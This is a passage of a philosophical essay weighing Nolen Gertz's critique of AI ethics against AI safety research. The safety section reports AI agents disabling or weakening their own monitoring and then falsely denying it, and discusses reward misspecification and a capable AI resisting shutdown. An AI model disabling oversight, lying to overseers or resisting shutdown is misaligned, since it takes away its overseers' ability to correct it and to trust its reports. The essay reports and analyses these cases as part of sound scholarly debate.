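Gertz can answer that people need medicine, and that AI is necessary only as one of its tools. On this view, a diagnostic system does not justify a chatbot that writes birthday cards. The reply is sound, but it gives up the third premise as he states it, because some AI would then be both dangerous and necessary. Necessity is also a demanding standard. Nobody needs a bicycle, and cyclists die every year, yet few people think bicycles should be kept out of use. The claim that many uses of AI are not worth their dangers would be more plausible, though less striking, and Gertz would have to show it for each use.

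### When means determine ends

Gertz also has a reason to distrust the medical example. People believe they choose AI as a means to an end, such as health. He argues that they actually start with AI and choose ends to suit it, and his slide then puts "health" in quotation marks. A hospital might come to define health as whatever its software can measure, such as blood pressure and hours of sleep, and stop asking whether a patient still enjoys a meal. This could well happen, but it doesn't justify dismissing the diagnostic study, because someone with an undiscovered tumour had a reason to want to know about it long before anyone built the system.

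Gertz's main example is writing. People first treat writing as a set of tasks, then assume that they should do any task as efficiently as possible, so ChatGPT looks like the best way to write. Gertz says this belief in efficiency is based on a value that the technological world needs in order to continue, rather than on a human value.

The first step matters most. Suppose a student has to write an essay on whether it is wrong to eat meat. Seen as a list of tasks, the essay requires finding sources, summarising the arguments, writing a draft and correcting the grammar, and a chatbot can do all of that in minutes. But if the student wrote it himself, he might discover while struggling with the third paragraph that he no longer believed the first. That discovery isn't on the list, so a student who goes by the list has no reason to avoid the chatbot.

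The text of the slides doesn't name a source for this argument, but it almost certainly comes from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French philosopher, sociologist and theologian. In a 2023 essay on Ellul for Commonweal, Gertz describes the same reversal of means and ends and uses the same example of writing. Ellul wrote about "technique", meaning the most efficient methods in every field of human activity, not just machines. He feared that people had come to use "good" to mean only "efficient". Gertz applies this to students, who see a paper as a means to a degree, the degree as a means to a job and the job as a means to money. They therefore consider a quicker way to produce the paper a better one.

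Efficiency can also serve values that people already have. A nurse who lets software write up her notes may want to spend the time with patients. The argument works only where doing something is part of the point. Students were also buying essays long before ChatGPT. Gertz could accept this, since he writes in Commonweal that technique is a far more fundamental threat than AI. But then the choice to adopt AI would matter less than the talk implies, because a university that refused AI and changed nothing else would still have students who wanted the degree without writing the essay.

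This premise also fits awkwardly with Gertz's complaint about inevitability. If means determine people's ends, there seems little point in asking people to choose other ends. Gertz answers a version of this objection in the Ellul essay. He says that critics misread Ellul as a determinist, when Ellul was pessimistic because he saw that human decisions drive technology. Ellul named three ways out: nuclear war, divine intervention, and people waking up to what they had made. Gertz says Ellul wrote in the hope of the third. Ellul may have been more pessimistic than that. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that he sent a conference on technology an essay doubting that rational control of technology was still possible. Gertz needs the milder view that means push people towards certain ends without fixing them.

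### Verbeek on working from within

If technologies shape what people value, they also shape the values of the ethicists who judge them. Peter-Paul Verbeek, who like Gertz builds on Ihde and has worked at Twente, draws a conclusion from this that conflicts with the talk. *Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) argues that ethicists can't act as border guards between humanity and technology, because no such border exists. To Verbeek, opposing technology makes as little sense as opposing gravity or language. Antenatal scans, for example, help to shape what an unborn child is for its parents and inform their decisions about abortion. He therefore argues that ethicists should "accompany" technologies by working with designers to anticipate a device's effects on people, assess those effects and design for better ones.

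The comparison with language does not show that people must accept any particular technology. People cannot step outside language, but they can decline to learn a specific one, such as Esperanto. Similarly, a hospital can decline to buy a system even though its staff have always lived with technology. Verbeek accepts that people can reject a technology, and he follows Michel Foucault in looking for what is contingent in things that seem necessary. Applying that approach to the claim that AI is here to stay would lead to Gertz's question.

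The two therefore disagree more about where ethicists should work than about whether they may refuse a technology. Suppose a care home and a software firm are developing cameras that detect when residents fall. An ethicist on the team can persuade the engineers to blur the images and keep cameras out of the bathrooms. But by then the home has signed a contract, and it is late to ask whether residents would rather have another night nurse. An ethicist who only asks about the nurse can do little to improve the cameras if the home buys them anyway. Both jobs are worth doing, but Gertz's complaint is fair if nearly all ethicists work on development teams.

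### Company principles and ethics teams

Gertz says fairly little about industry in this argument. He remarks on the slides that AI ethics offers technology companies a great many principles. In Commonweal, following Ellul, he adds that politicians can't regulate these companies without the companies' help, so the prospects for regulation depend on insiders and lobbyists. Others accuse companies of using ethicists for show. *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, calls this "ethics-washing", the co-opting of ethicists by commercial actors.

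Company principles mostly fit Gertz's description. In *There's no such thing as ethical AI*, Chatfield lists the headings that Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind use for their principles. AI should treat people fairly, perform reliably, be explainable, respect privacy, serve socially beneficial purposes and remain under meaningful human control. Nearly all of these concern how a system should work once somebody has decided to build it, and the requirement of a beneficial purpose is the one most likely to lead a company not to build a system at all.

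An ethics team at a firm about to launch a companion chatbot for lonely people might check that the chatbot keeps conversations private, works as well in Turkish as in English and makes clear that it is a machine. The chatbot could pass every check without anyone asking whether lonely people are better off with it. One could test whether Gertz's argument applies to a particular firm by finding out whether its ethics team has the power to stop a launch and has ever used it.

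Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, attacks the principles themselves. He calls them meaningless because they are contested or incoherent and so hard to apply, isolated because industry and education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Hendrix (2022), in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, notes that Munn points to more than 80 lists of such principles. Enforcement would partly answer Munn's complaint, but not Gertz's, because a regulator could fine the chatbot firm for every leaked conversation without ever considering whether the product should exist. The EU's nudification ban partly answers both complaints, because it forbids a kind of product and has the force of law.

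Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, argues that criticising AI easily becomes a way for people to obscure their own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. Gertz is less open to this charge than most critics, since he blames users for what they do with technology.

### Does the argument need Nietzsche?

Neither the abstract nor the text of the slides mentions Nietzsche or nihilism, so any link to Gertz's wider critique is a reconstruction. One possible reconstruction is that AI ethics is a form of passive nihilism. Passive nihilists look for an authority to decide for them. On this reading, AI ethicists who call AI inevitable have found that authority in technological progress, so they no longer have to decide whether AI should be part of people's lives. They keep busy with principles and audits, which raise more manageable questions, and they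 accept efficiency as a value without having chosen it.

Some related material supports this reading. *AI and the machinization of humans* also criticises passive decision-making, and Gertz draws on Weizenbaum both there and in the talk. In a 1985 interview, excerpted by Today in Science History, Weizenbaum took a position very close to Gertz's thesis, describing dependence on computers as the latest and most extreme way of using technology to escape the burden of acting as an independent agent.

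But the argument doesn't need the link to Nietzsche. A utilitarian who has never read him can object that ethicists can't know whether they are doing any good if they never compare using AI with not using it. Passive nihilism would only explain why they don't make the comparison, and there are other explanations. They may need grants, work on existing projects, or have concluded that AI will spread whatever they write. Even if some of them are evading a decision, it doesn't follow that they should have decided against AI. By leaving Nietzsche out, Gertz doesn't have to prove anything about his colleagues' motives.

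### What Gertz would ask first

Gertz says in his abstract that ethicists should take more seriously the question of whether AI is itself a benefit or a risk. He then asks for whom it is a benefit or a risk, who decides what counts as either, and what people mean by "AI". Perhaps the most important question, he writes, is why people take the adoption of AI for granted before they have answers.

A university considering buying a chatbot for all its students could work through this list. The chatbot may greatly help a student writing in a third language but harm one who came to learn how to write. The board, which signs the contract, may count benefits differently from the teachers. Asking what "AI" means would lead the university to consider software that transcribes lectures separately from software that writes essays. Some of the questions may have no answer until people have used the chatbot,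 so one department might have to try it for a year. Gertz gives no rule for when ethicists have asked enough, and waiting can also do harm, as the diagnostic study suggests.

He says more about which values should guide the answers in "Beauvoir versus Behavior Change", a 2024 article written with Deger Ozkaramanli for the journal *Design Issues*. University of Twente's *New article on the ethics and politics of design* reproduces the abstract. Designers can make products that steer people towards social goals such as sustainability or public health. Such products restrict individual freedom, but they seem necessary because people resist giving it up for the good of society. The usual responses range from technocratic to democratic. "Libertarian paternalism", which steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise, falls in between. Gertz and Ozkaramanli object that all these responses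 treat freedom as a barrier to overcome. Drawing on the existentialist Simone de Beauvoir, they argue that freedom is the basis of all moral values, so designers can't simply weigh it against the others.

The abstract is about design in general, but the idea also applies to AI principles. In the list taken from bioethics, autonomy is listed with doing good and justice, so a company might trade a little autonomy for more of the others. If Gertz and Ozkaramanli are right, that trade makes no sense, because the other values depend on freedom. People would then need a real chance to refuse AI, and consenting to a well-designed version would not be enough.

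It is hard to avoid weighing freedom against other values, though. A speed bump restricts drivers so that children can cross the road, and somebody has to decide how much restriction is justified. Freedom also counts in favour of some uses of AI. An adult who has thought it over may want a chatbot to talk to. If ethicists persuaded a government to ban such chatbots, they would be treating that person's freedom as a barrier, just as Gertz and Ozkaramanli accuse designers of doing.

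## Where Gertz differs from AI safety research

Gertz has published almost nothing on AI safety, the research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The slides for his 2025 talk include one line on it, that AI is an existential threat, "so we need to control it!" He was also due to speak at a conference on *Frankenstein* and AI in October 2026, announced in University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give keynote* (2026). The organisers read the novel as a warning about creating agents that people don't understand and that don't share their values. Safety researchers describe their problem similarly, but the announcement doesn't describe what Gertz planned to argue. Any comparison with the field therefore depends on reconstructing his views, mostly from what he says about AI in general and about the hope that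 technology will save people.

### The safety argument

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report names three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine control, for example by hiding their actions from the people monitoring them. They must tend to use those abilities harmfully. And people must deploy them where they can do damage, for example with permission to run code or move money.

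A system can meet the second condition without malice. Developers reward a model for outputs that score well, but the score is an imperfect measure of what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made a system better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. That mistake is harmless in a game, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal might resist being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

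Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed only early signs of these capabilities. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. By October, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI was describing two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These incidents fall far short of a permanent loss of control, but they are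 the kind of behaviour we would expect if the argument were right.

Gertz groups this argument with the rest of AI ethics because he thinks it also goes straight from naming a danger to managing it. On his view, a researcher who wants to control a dangerous AI has already accepted that there will be one.

Studying how to make AI safe doesn't necessarily mean accepting that it should be built. An epidemiologist who studies how to contain a virus hasn't accepted that anyone should release it. The charge that safety researchers have accepted AI's development is stronger against the many whose employers build it.

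### The claim that AI does not exist

The publisher's description of the 2024 edition of *Nihilism and Technology* mentions Gertz's claim that AI doesn't exist but doesn't explain it. The slides are a better guide because they also make the claim and base it on Weizenbaum.

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), Weizenbaum describes how people quickly became emotionally involved with the program and treated it as human. Psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients, and members of the public claimed that ELIZA had shown how computers could understand language in general. Weizenbaum, who knew how simple the program was, repeatedly denied that it had.

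Weizenbaum's colleagues Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who led MIT's AI project, had no doubt that machines would one day think as humans do, according to *Nervous System*, a column by the consultancy BRG. Gertz reduces the dispute between Minsky and Weizenbaum to two sentences. Both men accept that people can't understand large programs. In his version, Minsky concludes that the programs are intelligent, and Weizenbaum replies that people only call them intelligent because they can't understand them. Gertz adds in his slides that Weizenbaum regarded AI as a "sham", because it didn't exist, and a "scam" to raise money from people who believed it did.

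Weizenbaum is right that not understanding a program is no evidence that it thinks, though it is no evidence against that either. Safety researchers conclude, more practically, that nobody can be sure what a program will do if nobody understands it.

"AI doesn't exist" can mean several things, and a result from 2026 helps separate them. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis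 Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood the proof.

Gertz may mean that no machine thinks. If thinking is working through a problem to a correct conclusion, the system that found the proof was thinking. If thinking also requires experience, or caring about the answer, the proof doesn't show whether the system was thinking, and Gertz's claim could still be true. Weizenbaum seems to have meant something similar, since BRG reports his view that human therapists at least have real emotions, whereas ELIZA could not care about anyone. Safety researchers don't have to deny this version of the claim. Bengio and colleagues define dangerous capabilities by a system's observable outputs and effects, without assuming anything about whether it is conscious.

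Or he may mean that the label is misleading. The same word covers a spam filter and a system that proves theorems, and "intelligence" encourages people to trust a chatbot's advice as they would a wise friend's. That is a fair complaint, and ELIZA's users are good evidence for it. But something can have a misleading name and still exist. Safety researchers could talk about highly capable software instead, and their argument would be the same.

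"Sham" most naturally suggests that the systems can't do what people claim. This was true of ELIZA, which people claimed could understand language. It is false of the best systems of 2026, because a system that can't reason at all couldn't settle a problem that had defeated specialists for years. Companies still exaggerate, and some products do much less than advertised, but those are complaints about particular sellers. Gertz can't rely much on this reading, since he also says that AI is dangerous. A useless machine could waste electricity and mislead people who trusted it, but it couldn't do most of what safety researchers fear. The safety argument depends on machines being capable, which doesn't require them to think in Weizenbaum's sense.

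### Refusing AI even if it exists

Near the end of the slides, Gertz gives a fallback argument that doesn't depend on any of this. He says Weizenbaum concluded that people shouldn't use AI even if it existed, because "even right answers would be arrived at wrongly".

This is convincing for some decisions. Suppose a judge and a program would both send a defendant to prison for two years. The judge knows what it means to lose two years of a life and can answer for taking them away, and the defendant has a claim to be judged by someone like that. Weizenbaum made a similar point about therapy. Front Porch Republic quotes him asking what image of a patient a psychiatrist can have if the psychiatrist sees himself as "an information processor following rules".

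The argument doesn't work for the proof. Nobody is entitled to have a human find a theorem first, and experts could follow the reasoning once they had it. Mathematicians may miss the understanding they would have gained by finding the proof themselves, but that doesn't make it wrong. Weizenbaum's principle is therefore a reason to keep AI out of decisions in which people owe one another judgement or care, but not a reason never to use it. Floyd, in *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT*, also starts from Weizenbaum and criticises ChatGPT for replacing truth with a probabilistic substitute. Floyd still allows for responsible use within a human learning culture that insists on truthfulness and tries to make people more competent.

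The narrower principle is useful to safety researchers too. If a government accepted Weizenbaum's reasons and kept AI systems from deciding prison sentences or military strikes, it would also be limiting where those systems could do harm, which is Bengio and colleagues' third condition.

### Technology as salvation

The title of the last chapter in the 2024 edition, "The AI Christ", suggests that Gertz sees AI as a modern redeemer. The publisher's description supports this reading. According to the description, people now look to technologies they once thought impossible to save them from climate change, and looking to "superhuman beings to save us from ourselves" is nothing new. Embracing such fantasies is a way of trying to escape from reality.

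This extends his earlier charge that transhumanists keep traditional moral values in a new form. Greenaway explains in the LSE review that they replace the dead God with a perfected human who has yet to appear. Poulos reports in The New Atlantis that Gertz, following Nietzsche, thinks self-denial drives what people call progress, because they want something nonhuman to come into their lives.

Gertz discusses death in the abstract of a talk scheduled for 25 November 2026, published in University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give talk in Lisbon* (2026). In the talk, which comes from a forthcoming book, "Cyber Cinema", he argues that films have taught people to see death as a "problem" for technology to solve. In *The Colossus of New York* (1958), a brain surgeon tries to save his son by moving his brain into a robot. In *Zardoz* (1974), an AI has made people immortal,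 and they find their lives so empty that they are desperate to die. Gertz says the 1958 film came decades before anyone had discussed "Transhumanism" or "Longtermism". He is wrong about transhumanism, because the biologist Julian Huxley published an essay with that title in 1957.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The abstract mentions it only once, next to transhumanism. Some people hold both views, but longtermism doesn't require transhumanism, because the future people longtermists care about could have ordinary human lifespans. Safety research doesn't depend on either view, since an AI system that killed millions of people in 2030 would be a disaster for people alive today.

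Gertz's criticism is most persuasive when the hope of rescue replaces action. A minister who puts off cutting emissions, expecting a future AI to find a remedy, may never get one. But an engineer who uses AI to design a better battery is already working on the problem. Gertz doesn't separate these cases in his slides, since he sets the hope that AI could solve climate change against the objection that it is already speeding it up. Both could be true, and finding AI's net effect would require comparing the emissions it causes with those it prevents.

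The same distinction applies to death. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and might join a long line of "technological miracles". The phrase fits Gertz's thesis, but Amodei also says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who wishes his father had lived to get the treatment isn't turning against human life. *Zardoz* warns against living for ever, and that warning gives little reason to oppose curing cancer.

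### What is under threat, and when

Part of the disagreement is about the word "existential". Writers on existential risk generally use it for threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, remarks that these writers never seem to discuss what the word means. For an existentialist such as Sartre, it concerns what it is like to have to choose how to live. Eisikovits (2023) argues in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that the danger lies in how people see their own humanity, and Gertz has the same kind of worry. Humanity could survive and still lose what he wants to protect, though a safety researcher can answer that extinction would destroy that as well.

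The two sides also differ on when the harm occurs. In a review of *Nihilism and Technology*, Umbrello (2020) reads Gertz as saying that the dangers of technology come from a daily trend towards nihilistic relations with it, not from existential risks. On this view, the harm is already happening, a little at a time, whenever someone hands over a decision. Safety researchers have to rely on evidence from smaller failures and experiments, because the worst harms they fear haven't happened. Bengio and colleagues admit that this evidence can't yet show reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. The habits Gertz describes are already widespread, but he has done much more to interpret them than to measure their effects.

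Safety researchers have begun to collect evidence that Gertz could use. Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to human autonomy, which they describe as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. In one study they cite, clinicians who had used AI for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort fits the ordinary explanation that people use AI for convenience. The effect of attitude is closer to Gertz's idea that people want an authority, although someone can trust a machine too much without trying to escape from anything.

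Some safety researchers also worry about a loss of control in which no machine rebels. Bengio and colleagues use the term passive loss of control for cases where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer run their own institutions, though their chapter on loss of control concentrates on active loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a similar possibility, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. If a town council approved every budget its software proposed, after ten years the councillors might no longer know how to write one. Gertz and these researchers would both see this as a problem, but Gertz would also ask whether the councillors were relieved to stop deciding.

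### Halting, pacing and refusing

Some people who fear losing control of AI want to refuse it, or at least its most powerful forms. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development, US lawmakers demanded stronger measures. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports calls for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. So Gertz's complaint that people go straight from recognizing the danger to trying to manage it doesn't apply to everyone who takes the danger seriously.

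Gertz and the supporters of a ban start from nearly opposite beliefs, however. The supporters think AI may become too powerful to control, while Gertz says it doesn't exist. If every company stopped at its present models, the supporters might have most of what they wanted, but ChatGPT, which Gertz thinks shouldn't exist, would still be advising people on whether to leave their marriages.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes slowing it down by law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and wider rules on the pace of the most advanced models.

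Gertz could fairly object to "infeasible", as he does to calling AI inevitable. "Undesirable" is harder for him to dismiss, because Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and he recalls wondering whether to work on AI at all. He has therefore asked the question that Gertz accuses AI ethicists of leaving out, and his answer suits his company.

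Other critics examine that answer more closely than Gertz has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz takes the risk of powerful AI very seriously and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Gertz that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial races but doesn't want the head of the leading company to set the pace. Karpf thinks that money determines how technology develops, and that regulation can change which uses are profitable.

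Pacing AI development would do little about the harm that most concerns Gertz. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities doesn't help someone who already lets it make decisions for them, and Amodei expects progress to seem fast even after a slowdown. A slower pace could give schools and hospitals time to ask whether they want these systems, but they would have to raise that question themselves, because Amodei's proposals are about making powerful models safe.

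### Motives and dangers

One could extend Gertz's critique of salvation to people who fear AI, though his slides don't go that far. On this reading, they have kept the old religion but replaced the redeemer with a devil. A safety researcher can reply that explaining why people fear a danger doesn't show that the danger is unreal. For example, whether an AI agent disables its monitoring depends on things like its training and permissions, and researchers can test for this whatever their reasons for being afraid.

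This reply is effective against anyone who dismisses the risk as a fantasy. It doesn't explain why people who think AI could kill everyone should keep building it, which is the better question behind Gertz's slide.

People's motives for using AI may also affect how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues say that economic incentives, strategic pressures and the hope of a lasting advantage shape decisions about where to deploy AI. If Gertz is right, people also deploy it because they want to avoid making decisions. A manager might let a system choose whom to dismiss even when this saves no money, and removing commercial pressure would not be enough to stop that. Researchers could test Gertz's claim by checking whether organisations hand over decisions that take little time but that nobody wants to answer for.
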